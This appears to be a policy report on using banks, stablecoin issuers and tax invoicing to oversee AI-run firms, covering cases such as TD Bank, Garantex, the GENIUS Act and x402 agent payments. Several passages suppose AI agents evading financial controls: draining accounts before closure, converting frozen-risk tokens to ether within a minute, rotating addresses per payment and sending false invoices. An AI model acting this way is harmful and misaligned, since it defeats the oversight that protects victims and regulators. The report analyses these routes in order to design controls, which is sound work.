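The bank that holds a firm's main account sees more than a card network does, because it sees both what customers pay in and what the firm pays its factory, warehouse and owner. The law has required American banks to monitor their customers for the government since the 1970s, and most countries now have similar laws. Whether banks actually do so depends largely on their supervisors. In the United States, the Supreme Court and regulators have recently limited what officials may ask a bank to do about a firm that has broken no law.

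### What a bank has to do

The main American statute is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, describes its current requirements in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). A bank must verify who its customers are and keep checking on them. It needs internal controls, trained staff, independent tests of the system and a named person responsible for it. It must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day and file a suspicious activity report on a transaction that might indicate money laundering, tax evasion or another crime.

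If the heater importer opened an account, the bank would normally ask who owns at least a quarter of the company and which person manages or controls it. The rules are written for a human in that role, so the importer would probably name its owner, who looks at the balance once a month. The bank's software would then compare the payments with a list of scenarios, such as cash deposits just under $10,000 or money that leaves as soon as it arrives. A match raises an alert, which an analyst traditionally investigates. If the analyst can't explain the payments, the bank reports them to FinCEN, which runs the reporting system.

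BuzzFeed News notes that banks can report a transaction and still process it and profit from it. A bank that does this only observes the payment, and it acts as a chokepoint only if it blocks the money or closes the account. The scenarios are also designed to detect laundering, not bad products. Regular payments to one factory match none of them, even if the factory has switched to a cheaper thermostat.

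FinCEN can fine banks itself, but it leaves the routine examinations to the regulators that already supervise them.

| | Who examines banks | Who receives their reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) or the Federal Reserve, depending on the bank | FinCEN |
| United Kingdom | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | National Crime Agency |
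| European Union | National supervisors; from 2028 a new EU authority will directly supervise about 40 high-risk institutions | Each country's financial intelligence unit |

### What TD Bank didn't monitor

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to break the Bank Secrecy Act. From 1 January 2018 to 12 April 2024, its automated system did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, although its compliance programme appeared adequate on paper. The fullest short account is the Justice Department's announcement, republished by the IRS as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

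The bank left these payments out deliberately. As its profits and risks grew, senior executives insisted that its budget stay the same from year to year, a policy known internally as the "flat cost paradigm". The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, even when it introduced services such as Zelle, which lets people send each other money instantly.

Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023. One put large amounts of cash into accounts in other people's names and gave bank employees gift cards worth over $57,000 to keep the deposits going. In the second, a jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell companies' accounts before the bank reported it. The third deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia, with help from five employees who issued dozens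 of bank cards.

Federal regulators and the bank's internal auditors had repeatedly warned about the monitoring system over the decade, but the bank did not report its own failings. Employees had noticed too, and one manager emailed another about a laundering scheme, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL" (Fortune, 2024). The case came from criminal investigators at the tax service and the Drug Enforcement Administration, together with the FDIC's inspector general, with help from the police department of Morristown, New Jersey, among others. The Justice Department doesn't describe the first lead, but the mix of agencies suggests that investigators followed the launderers to the bank.

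TD Bank agreed to pay the Justice Department $1.89 billion, and its penalties across all agencies came to about $3.1 billion. It also accepted a three-year independent monitor and, as Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reports, a $434 billion cap on its US banks' assets. The cap may have hurt the bank more than the fines, since it limits the growth that executives had put ahead of compliance.

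TD Bank would have been very unlikely to notice the heater importer. The importer handles no cash, and it would probably pay its American suppliers through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network for direct transfers between US bank accounts. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* confirms that the bank's monitoring system excluded all domestic ACH payments. The bank would have had the owner's name and a complete record of those payments, but no software checking them for unusual activity.

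TD Bank was also slow to close accounts, and more than $5 billion passed through them after it had decided to do so. An AI agent would need only an afternoon to move a business's money out of such an account, which might take a person weeks.

American supervisors may now intervene less often. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). A later article, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026), explains that the rule sets a higher standard for formally criticizing a bank. The rule probably matters less for money laundering than for other topics, because a bank that fails to monitor payments is breaking a specific law. But TD Bank ignored years of warnings even under the older, stricter approach.

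### Reports that few people read

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is up from 4.3 million three years earlier. FinCEN doesn't say how many of these reports anyone read, and may not know. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes a GAO finding that law enforcement agencies give FinCEN limited data on how they use banks' reports.

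The available figures measure slightly different things.

| Evidence | Finding | Why it isn't a count of reports read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAO, cash reports filed 2014–2023 | Law enforcement opened 5.4% through FinCEN's portal | These mostly describe lawful transactions; excludes agencies' own systems |
| GAO, reports on cash split up to avoid the $10,000 rule | Over 900,000 cases reported a year; over 450,000 openings a year | One report can be opened several times |
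| Bank Policy Institute, 2017 | Investigators followed up a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports | An investigator can read a report without contacting the bank |

The last row comes from Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks by a group that lobbies for them. Sources told BuzzFeed News, for an investigation based partly on a huge collection of these reports, that most are never read. That seems likely, though none of these figures proves it. Even the number of reports "opened" can overstate how many are read, since GAO found that portal users can download 5,000 at once.

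Investigators mostly use the reports to look up people they already suspect. They searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times in the year. The main subject appeared in a bank filing in 88.6% of the criminal cases that the US tax service opened, but only 11.7% of the cases began with such a filing. Roughly a tenth of all the cases began with a suspicious activity report.

Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimates that the IRS opens about 2,600 criminal investigations a year, which would mean that around 275 began with bank reports, or one for every 17,000 suspicious activity reports. Anthony, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that Congress should end the Bank Secrecy Act and make investigators get warrants. But the estimate covers only the IRS. The FBI arrested 5,957 people linked to bank reports in the same year, and FinCEN doesn't say how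 many of those cases began with the reports.

An archive would still help investigators look into an automated firm once somebody had complained about it. An investigator who searched for the heater importer might find reports from three banks, with the name of whoever opened each account. FinCEN can also send an investigator's list of names to nearly 14,000 financial institutions and ask whether they hold matching accounts. It did so 1,065 times in the year and got 64,259 positive answers. But if the owner had used a different stand-in for each company, a search for one stand-in's name would miss the other companies.

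Banks could connect such companies earlier by sharing information with one another. US law allows this sharing to identify money laundering or terrorism, and over 7,200 institutions have registered for it. Yet only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing.

In October 2025, FinCEN advised banks to file fewer reports (Rubenfeld, 2025, *FinCEN continues US deregulatory push, telling banks to file fewer reports*). This advice makes sense if people have to read the reports, but an AI system could read all 13,000 filed each day and look for companies that share a supplier or a pattern of payments. Fewer reports would still save banks money and protect innocent customers' privacy, but they would also limit what such a system could find.

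### When AI does the checking

Banks have a reason to automate this work because it takes so much labor. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed over 14,000 people on it and reviewed 16 million alerts in 2017. About one in 25 of those alerts led to a report. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) describes banks and financial technology companies as racing to deploy AI agents. It is much harder to establish how many alerts these agents now close without an analyst.

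Regulators are also turning to AI. The FCA is about to take over money laundering supervision of some 60,000 legal practices, accountants and company service providers, in addition to the roughly 35,500 firms it already regulates. The company service providers matter here because they include businesses that sell addresses and directors to companies. PYMNTS reports that the FCA plans to use generative AI to speed up authorisations and sort the information that firms send in. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June 2026 that it was also exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. The agents would process a billion rows of data a day, and human supervisors would still apply their own judgment.

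In that plan a human still decides what to do about a suspected case. American law instead requires each bank to name somebody responsible for compliance, but the duties GAO lists don't include having a person read each alert. As banks automate, their staff will probably see mainly the cases that the software passes on, plus a sample of the rest if the bank chooses to check one. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust the machine's output. Reviewers will find that difficult if they never see the alerts the machine dismissed.

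AI could have fixed TD Bank's problem. The bank left payments unmonitored to save money, and software could have examined every payment cheaply enough to fit even a flat budget. It also wouldn't have accepted gift cards as bribes. But if executives had told it to ignore ACH payments, it would probably have done so, and fewer employees would have been there to object. A bank that replaces its analysts also loses potential informants, just as an automated firm does. FinCEN evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals from its whistleblower programme in the year, and it is working on a rule to pay informants.

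A supervisor can partly make up for this by testing the software directly. An examiner could feed the bank's system invented payments that resemble a known laundering scheme and see whether it raises an alert. If TD Bank's examiners had done this with ACH transfers, the missing 92% would have been hard to overlook.

### Operation Choke Point

Banks can close an account without proving that the customer did anything wrong, so they appeal to an official who wants to stop a firm quickly but lacks the evidence to convince a court. The best-known American attempt to use banks against whole groups of risky merchants is Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013.

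The Justice Department investigated banks and the payment processors that collected money for merchants. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Justice Department to End Obama-Era 'Operation Choke Point'* describes the department's stated aim as rooting out fraud by banks and processors and cutting dishonest merchants off from the banking system. The aim was reasonable, because a processor that sees a merchant's customers repeatedly reverse their payments has good evidence of fraud but earns fees by ignoring it.

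The investigations also discouraged banks from serving lawful businesses. According to *Operation Choke Point is Over*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the programme, early subpoenas had FDIC guidance for banks attached. The FDIC had also published a list of supposedly high-risk merchants that put lawful trades such as firearms and payday lending alongside Ponzi schemes. A bank that earned a few thousand dollars a year from a payday lender had little reason to risk a federal investigation by keeping it as a customer, even if the lender was honest.

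The FDIC withdrew the list, and in August 2017 the Trump administration's Justice Department told Congress in a letter that the operation was over. The department called the programme "a misguided initiative" and agreed that officials shouldn't target law-abiding businesses for being in an industry that an administration might disfavour, as Manatt's *Regulators Repudiate Operation Choke Point at Lawmakers’ Request* reports. It also acknowledged that responses to some subpoenas had uncovered other crimes. The operation ended because a new administration disliked it, and no court had ruled on whether it was legal.

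A regulator that put AI-run firms on a similar list would probably get a similar result. Banks would close the accounts of firms that disclosed they were AI-run, including careful ones like Andon Labs' shop, and other firms would learn not to disclose it. Investigating a bank over one customer's false invoices avoids this, because it gives the other customers no reason to hide that they are run by AI.

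### NRA v. Vullo

The Supreme Court has since ruled on a case about this kind of pressure, though it involved insurers more than banks. Maria Vullo headed the New York department that regulates both. In 2017 the department investigated Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA) promoted. It found that the policy illegally covered gun owners for intentional crimes and that the NRA had no licence to promote it.

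The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) describes what the NRA says happened next. Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and told them that the department would be less interested in Lloyd's other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She then wrote to the insurers and financial institutions the department regulated, encouraging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Three insurance companies later admitted breaking the law, paid multimillion-dollar fines and agreed not to provide any NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones.

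The justices unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade businesses to avoid it, but may not threaten them in order to punish the group for what it says. To tell persuasion from a threat, courts look at how much power the official has over the business, what the official said and how the business reacted. The insurance was illegal, but that didn't defeat the NRA's case, because the NRA claimed that the department had enforced the law selectively to suppress the group's views.

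The ruling still allows ordinary enforcement, such as fining the NRA or an insurer for an illegal policy, and Vullo could still have condemned the NRA in public. The NRA also didn't win its case. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the claims, partly because enforcement against an insurer was so indirectly linked to harm to the NRA's speech (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). The Supreme Court let that decision stand in February 2026 (Foretek, *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*, 2026). An official who did the same today would find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

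*Vullo* would be little help to the heater importer, which doesn't express opinions that an official might want to suppress. It might be more help to a newsletter run by software. If a state official threatened the newsletter's bank over the newsletter's articles, the owner could cite *Vullo* whether a person or an AI agent had written them.

### The fair banking order

The newer rules protect lawful business as well as speech. In August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026) says the order targets banks that restrict services because of customers' political, religious or ideological beliefs. The OCC and FDIC carried out part of the order with a joint rule that took effect on 9 June 2026, and the Federal Reserve proposed its own version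 in February.

The joint rule stops examiners from criticising a bank over "reputation risk", which means, roughly, harm to the bank's public image that has no clear and direct link to its own condition (Goodwin, *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk*, 2026). Examiners also may not require or even encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's views or protected speech, and the rule forbids action meant to discourage lawful business activities that officials disfavour "for political reasons" (OCC and FDIC, *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026).

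An examiner can therefore still criticise a bank that doesn't know who owns an AI-run customer, because banks have a legal duty to identify their customers. An examiner who wrote that AI-run firms make the bank look bad would be breaking the rule. It is less clear whether an agency could tell banks to avoid such firms because it considers them dangerous as a group. The firms would call that instruction political, even if the agency described it as a judgment about risk.

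The rule binds examiners, and a bank may still turn a customer away for its own reasons. But banks are under pressure to refuse fewer customers. A report by the OCC this autumn found that the nine largest US banks had denied services over reputation risk, although experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) suspected political motives behind it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to act against discriminatory account closures, but Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* casts doubt on its authority to do so. A bank that wanted to refuse an AI-run firm would be safest with a specific written reason, such as that the owner couldn't explain the payments.

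### Denton's controls, tested against the law

Denton, writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, proposes a two-tier financial system. People would keep their current freedom, while accounts that AI agents control would face extra rules, which governments could relax if the agents proved harmless. Some of the proposal needs no new law. The table applies the American rules above to its main parts, and the last two columns are this report's interpretation of those rules, not Denton's.

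| Proposal | What could happen now | What would probably need legislation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register accounts that agents control | Banks can ask; FinCEN could probably make them ask | A central register, with penalties for owners who stay off it |
| Cap what an agent can spend | A bank can set a limit in its contract | One cap for all agents' accounts at all banks |
| Flag unusual payments by agents | Banks must already monitor payments | Very little |
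| Prepare powers to deny service | Courts can freeze suspected criminal money; the Treasury can impose sanctions | An emergency power over a domestic firm that is dangerous but not suspected of a financial crime |

Registration matters most, because a cap on agents' accounts wouldn't apply to an account that the bank believes a person controls. Banks generally can't tell from the payments whether an agent operates an account, so they would have to ask the owner. If the owner lied, prosecutors could at least use the false statement. Registration would be easier in European countries, which already keep central registers of who holds each bank account and could add whether an agent operates it. In the UK, the Treasury could probably add the question by amending the money laundering regulations, without a new Act of Parliament.

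A compulsory cap is harder to fit into existing law. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify customers and report them, but don't generally limit how much a lawful business may spend. A cap low enough to contain a faulty agent would also stop the heater importer from paying for 2,000 heaters. A limit on payments to new recipients would cause the importer less trouble, but it would not have contained the Bottleneck Labs agent, which was invoicing strangers rather than paying them.

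The US government already has strong powers to deny financial services, but mostly to foreigners. In June 2025, FinCEN issued orders against three Mexican financial institutions, and in October it issued a rule that cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, from the American financial system. Neither power was designed for an American LLC whose AI agent is sending thousands of false invoices. Prosecutors could freeze the company's money as the proceeds of fraud, but they would first need evidence of the fraud and a judge's approval.

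Denton suggests that central banks could hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at risk, with consumer regulators running the register, or that a new authority could do both. In either case, acting under a statute would be much safer than having an official phone the firm's bank. The statute could allow intervention only for specified conduct, such as continuing to charge people after the owner has failed to stop the agent, and give the firm a hearing within days. These limits would avoid a blacklist like Operation Choke Point's. *Vullo* would still apply if an official used the power to silence a publisher.

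Even a well-drafted power might work too slowly. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign authorities to freeze money stolen through online fraud, and in the year to September 2025 they froze half of the $363 million that victims reported. An order to cut off an agent would have to reach every bank the firm uses before the agent moved the money. The order could go through the channel FinCEN already uses to query nearly 14,000 institutions, but it wouldn't reach money the agent had already turned into stablecoins.

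## Stablecoins: the closing of the Garantex exchange

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer keeps its value equal to that of a currency, usually the dollar. An AI agent can hold stablecoins without a bank account. It needs only a wallet, a pair of long numbers that software can generate in under a second. One number is an address, which works like an account number, and the other is a private key, which signs payments from that address. A firm that keeps its money this way avoids the identity checks and monitoring that the law requires banks to carry out, but it depends on the company that issued the tokens.

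### How a stablecoin works

The two largest dollar stablecoins are USDT, from the company Tether, and USDC, from Circle. Suppose a trading firm wants a million tokens.

1. The trading firm passes the issuer's identity check and sends $1 million to the issuer's bank account. The issuer creates a million tokens at the firm's address. It keeps the dollars in reserve, largely in short-term US government debt, and earns the interest.

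2. The firm sells the tokens to other people, who can pass them on. To make a payment, a holder signs an instruction with the private key. The computers that run the blockchain, a shared public ledger, check the signature and change the two balances. The issuer doesn't have to approve anything.

3. Eventually a customer of the issuer sends the tokens back. The issuer destroys them and pays out dollars. Most other holders sell their tokens on an exchange, which sends the money to their bank account.

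The issuer knows its own customers' names, but between issue and redemption it sees only addresses and amounts, which everyone else can see too. *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that governments and private analysts can trace payments on many of these public ledgers.

The tokens exist only as entries in a program that the issuer wrote. The program checks a list of blocked addresses before every transfer, and only the issuer can change the list. The issuer doesn't have the holder's private key, so it can't sign a payment from the holder's address. But once it blocks the address, the holder can't move the tokens either. Tether can also destroy blocked tokens and create the same number at an address that the police control, which has the same effect as seizing them.

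Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer that could freeze them, but their prices swing too much to suit a firm that has to pay a factory next month.

### The raid on Garantex

Garantex was a Moscow-based exchange where people traded roubles for cryptocurrency. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022 for laundering money from ransomware and online drug markets, but it kept operating for almost three more years. According to the US Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*, Garantex moved its working funds to new addresses every day so that American exchanges would not recognise them.

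On 6 March 2025 the US Secret Service seized three of Garantex's domain names, while German and Finnish police took its servers. US authorities also froze over $26 million. Tether (2025) put its share of the freeze at $23 million. Investigators had already obtained earlier copies of the servers, including the customer database, so they may have learned more from the exchange's own records than from the blockchain.

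Garantex had processed at least $96 billion since April 2019, or about $44 million a day. The $26 million equaled about 14 hours of average volume. Losing the website and servers probably did more damage, but Garantex had prepared for that.

*Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, found that Garantex began moving funds into a new rouble stablecoin called A7A5 in January 2025, weeks before the raid. Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch, and Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian bank, were behind the token. A new exchange, Grinex, then credited Garantex's customers with A7A5 equal to their frozen balances. A Grinex manager told Global Ledger, another tracing company, that customers were visiting the Garantex office while they moved their money to Grinex. Global Ledger also found that Grinex's wallet held 87.7% of all A7A5.

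| Date | Action | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2022 | US sanctions on Garantex | It kept trading and hid its addresses |
| March 2025 | Seizure of websites and servers; tokens frozen | Customers moved to Grinex within weeks |
| August 2025 | US and UK sanctions on Grinex | It kept trading for eight months |
| April 2026 | Theft of about $13.7 million from Grinex | It suspended all operations |
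| July 2026 | EU sanctions on people and companies behind A7A5 | Reports that month of a collapse in A7A5 trading |
| October 2026 | US sanctions on A7, the payment network around the token | Too early to tell |

The raid therefore closed one exchange for good but interrupted its business for only a few weeks. TRM Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), judged that the raid "did not halt these activities". It is harder to establish how much business resumed. The Moscow Times (2026) cites a reported turnover of $100 billion for A7A5 by early 2026, more than Garantex handled in six years. But turnover counts a token again each time it changes hands, and Russian companies also use A7A5 to pay for foreign trade, so the figure doesn't show that all of Garantex's customers came back.

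Those who did come back ended up worse off, because they had held dollar tokens that people accept almost anywhere and got rouble tokens on an exchange that came under sanctions within months. Anyone who still had a balance there in April 2026 lost access to their money for a second time. Grinex suggested that Western intelligence agencies had carried out the theft, but ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis doubted this. The thieves had rapidly moved the stolen stablecoins through decentralised exchanges, as people do when they fear that the issuer will freeze the coins, whereas a government could have asked the issuer to freeze them.

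*Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026), from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, reports that trading in A7A5 had fallen by 96% by late July 2026 and attributes the fall to US and EU sanctions. The closure of Grinex probably contributed too. If the figure is right, more than a year of sanctions on successive companies sharply reduced trading, which the raid alone had not done.

An issuer can freeze only its own tokens, and only if it is willing. Tether helped the Secret Service, but the backers of A7A5 created the token to get around sanctions. An automated firm would find it hard to rely on a token like A7A5, because Garantex had a friendly bank and many customers who wanted roubles, while a supplier such as a Chinese heater factory has little use for the token. Garantex's daily change of addresses is much easier to copy, since an AI agent could use a new address for every payment. Investigators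 would then have to link the addresses, as the tracing companies did with Garantex, before they could ask an issuer to block them.

### Freeze orders under the GENIUS Act

Tether's help in the Garantex case was partly voluntary. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, makes such help a condition of issuing stablecoins in the United States. An issuer must be technically able to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze, destroy or prevent the transfer of its tokens, and must comply with them. An order must come from a court or an authorized federal agency, specify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal. With some exceptions, American exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin only if that issuer can and does obey such orders too.

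The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. The OCC finished its main rule in October 2026, covering reserves, redemption, custody and risk management, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule that it will write with the Treasury. The Act itself requires issuers to obey freeze orders, with or without that rule, but issuers still lack the OCC's detailed requirements on how to look for suspicious holders.

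This would help against the LLC whose agent sends thousands of false invoices. A judge who froze the company's bank account could also freeze its USDC, if somebody knew the addresses. But the Act gives officials no new grounds for acting, and an agent that learned of the investigation before the freeze could swap the tokens for ether in less than a minute.

### Software without an operator

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hide the link between two addresses. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 10 ether, into a pool with many other people's money and keeps a secret code. Whoever has the code can later withdraw the same sum to a new address. The program confirms that the code is valid without revealing which deposit it belongs to. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pools, which have run without an operator since.

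The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block foreigners' property, and the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs are not property, because no one can own them or keep others from using them. It left any update of the law to Congress. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its list in March 2025, the same month that police closed Garantex.

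Police could close Garantex because it had servers, websites and administrators. With Tornado Cash they could only pursue people, and the pools kept running while they did. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

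Issuers can freeze their stablecoins even inside such software. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, Circle blocked the sanctioned addresses and froze about $75,000 of USDC. To avoid this, a firm has to change its stablecoins into ether first and accept the risk that ether's price falls. An exchange may also refuse money that has come out of a pool.

### What AI agents buy

The best-known way for agents to pay in stablecoins is x402, a protocol that the American exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent asks a website for data, and the site replies with a price and an address. The agent signs a payment, and a company called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and covers the network fee. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and no person has to approve the purchase.

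FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) cites Chainalysis figures of more than 165 million payments, worth over $50 million, by September 2026. Of those on Base, Coinbase's own blockchain, 87% were for ten cents or less, and the largest category was the use of AI models. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.6 million payments on Base in a 30-day period ending in early August, averaging 5.5 cents each.

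Most of these payments were probably not purchases. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced the source and destination of the money in 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, money went back to the same wallet or circulated in a closed group. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in total and then stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 64% of payments were between wallets that appeared to be linked. One operator gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to the operator's own address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them.

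Some of this activity may be legitimate, because a company that holds wallets for its customers could look similar. Some may be testing, or an attempt to earn rewards or look busy. It costs the operators almost nothing because the facilitators pay the network fees, which totaled about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

| Measurement | All payments | What may be real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ling and colleagues, Base, 280 days | $44.1 million | $188,000 to $20.3 million in independent purchases |
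| TRM Labs, three blockchains, since May 2025 | $52.7 million | $154,000 to $1.9 million from AI agents |
| Bitquery, five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | "About the price of a used car" from AI agents |

The TRM Labs row comes from *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), which first removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6 and 7.5% looked like spending by AI agents. An ordinary script leaves the same record as an agent, so the test relied on signs such as paying varied prices and buying from more than one seller. It would miss an agent that buys the same data every hour. Hodge puts agents' spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which matches the stricter estimate of 0.6%. The looser estimate of 7.5% works out at about $120,000 a month, still less than many single shops take in.

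The total in Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) includes every payment with the same technical form. Nearly all of the money went through one bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains.

So far, x402 hardly lets a firm do business without banks. It also has its own chokepoints. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money was in USDC, which Circle can freeze, and a single facilitator handled 64% of the payments on Base in the data from Ling and colleagues. A facilitator that noticed an agent buying stolen data could refuse to submit its payments, although the agent could switch to a competitor or pay the fee itself. Monitoring would need new rules, because each payment is far below the amounts that trigger banks' alerts.

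### Does the money have to become dollars?

Denton's argument that governments can control AI agents through finance depends on firms having to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money somewhere. This is true of the heater importer at present. Households pay it by card, so it receives ordinary money and would have to buy tokens to hold any. The argument is weaker for a firm that sells software or data to customers who already hold tokens, and it weakens further with each supplier that accepts them. The importer's options are roughly as follows.

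| Expense | Can it pay in tokens? |
| --- | --- |
| Heaters from the factory | Sometimes; some exporters accept USDT |
| AI models and data | Partly, through x402 and similar services |
| Freelancers abroad | Often, if they agree |
| Employees in the United States | Not entirely; federal law requires the minimum wage in cash or its equivalent |
| Warehouse and advertising | Seldom |
| Customs duty and taxes | No |

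Workers may be among the easiest to persuade to accept payment in stablecoins. In a forfeiture case in June 2025, the Justice Department alleged that North Korean IT workers had asked their employers for wages in stablecoins.

A factory that accepts tokens usually has to change some of them into yuan to pay its staff. The factory's exchange or bank sees that conversion instead of the importer's. The factory's bank knows the factory, but it may see only a transfer from an exchange, with no sign that the buyer was an AI-run firm in Delaware. Conversion can therefore stop being a check on the firm long before everyone in the economy accepts tokens. A stablecoin debit card keeps a check on the buyer, because the shop receives dollars and the card issuer has to know its customer.

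The A7 network is the largest test of the argument so far. Although it had its own token and the support of a big bank, it still relied on companies in other countries, which used falsified documents to make its payments look like ordinary trade. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) reports that more than $17 billion passed through these companies between January 2025 and June 2026. Even a sanctions-evasion scheme this large could not get most foreign suppliers to take its token, which supports Denton. But the banks that handled the $17 billion mostly saw plausible invoices and let the money through. In October 2026, some 21 months after the payments began, FinCEN proposed to ban certain transfers involving these companies and gave banks a list of warning signs.

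A smaller firm could probably do more of its business without a bank than A7 did, because it needs only a few suppliers and can choose ones that take tokens. An app business that rents computing, hires freelancers and sells to token holders might operate this way for months. Its main unavoidable expense in dollars would be taxes, which the tax office could collect only if it knew about the firm's sales.

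## Tax: Mexico's electronic invoices

In the older system, which the United States still uses, a firm adds up its own sales and reports the total once a year. The tax office audits a small share of these returns, often years later. Other countries make firms send in each invoice as they issue it. Mexico is among the strictest, because an invoice there has no value for tax purposes until the tax authority, or a company it has authorised, approves it. This means an invoice can be refused when it is issued, whereas a tax office that relies on yearly returns can only review sales long after they happen.

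Invoices can reveal sales that banks miss. A business that pays in stablecoins still wants an invoice to reduce its own tax. Mexico also generally refuses a deduction for purchases above 2,000 pesos (roughly $100) unless the buyer paid by bank transfer, cheque or card, so few Mexican businesses would want to pay in stablecoins.

### One Mexican invoice

Suppose the heater importer operates in Mexico and sells 100 heaters to a hardware chain for 100,000 pesos. It adds 16,000 pesos of value added tax (VAT). Each business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its own purchases, and hands the rest to the state. The rules are in Mexico's fiscal code, the Cámara de Diputados' *Código Fiscal de la Federación* (1981), last amended in April 2026.

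1. Before its first sale, the firm needs a digital seal, a cryptographic key that the tax authority (SAT) has certified. Someone with a notarised power to act for the company must first get a personal electronic signature, which means appearing before SAT in person. The rest of the application is online.

2. The firm's software writes the invoice and stamps it with the seal. The invoice gives both parties' tax numbers, the type and quantity of goods, the unit price, the tax and the method of payment. When an importer sells goods on, it also gives the number of the customs document.

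3. The software sends the file to an authorised provider, a private company that checks invoices for SAT. The provider's system confirms that the required details are there and the seal is valid, then adds a serial number and SAT's own seal. This usually takes seconds, and SAT gets a copy.

4. The firm sends the approved file to the hardware chain, which can look up the serial number on SAT's website.

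5. The chain subtracts the 16,000 pesos from the VAT it owes. It also deducts the 100,000 pesos from its taxable profit, which saves another 30,000 pesos at Mexico's 30% company tax rate.

After the first step, an AI agent could do everything the seller has to do. A certificate lasts up to four years, and SAT can waive the visit when the holder renews it, so a person may have to appear only once.

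The code is stricter about responsibility. If a document carries the company's electronic signature, the law presumes that whoever managed the company at the time filed it, and accepts no evidence to the contrary. A manager therefore couldn't escape responsibility for a false return by blaming the AI agent, although an owner could pay somebody else to be the manager.

### Losing the seal

Articles 17-H and 17-H Bis let SAT suspend a firm's seal and then cancel it. SAT can do this when, for example, the firm hasn't filed tax returns, officials can't find it at its address, or its declared income doesn't match its invoices or bank statements.

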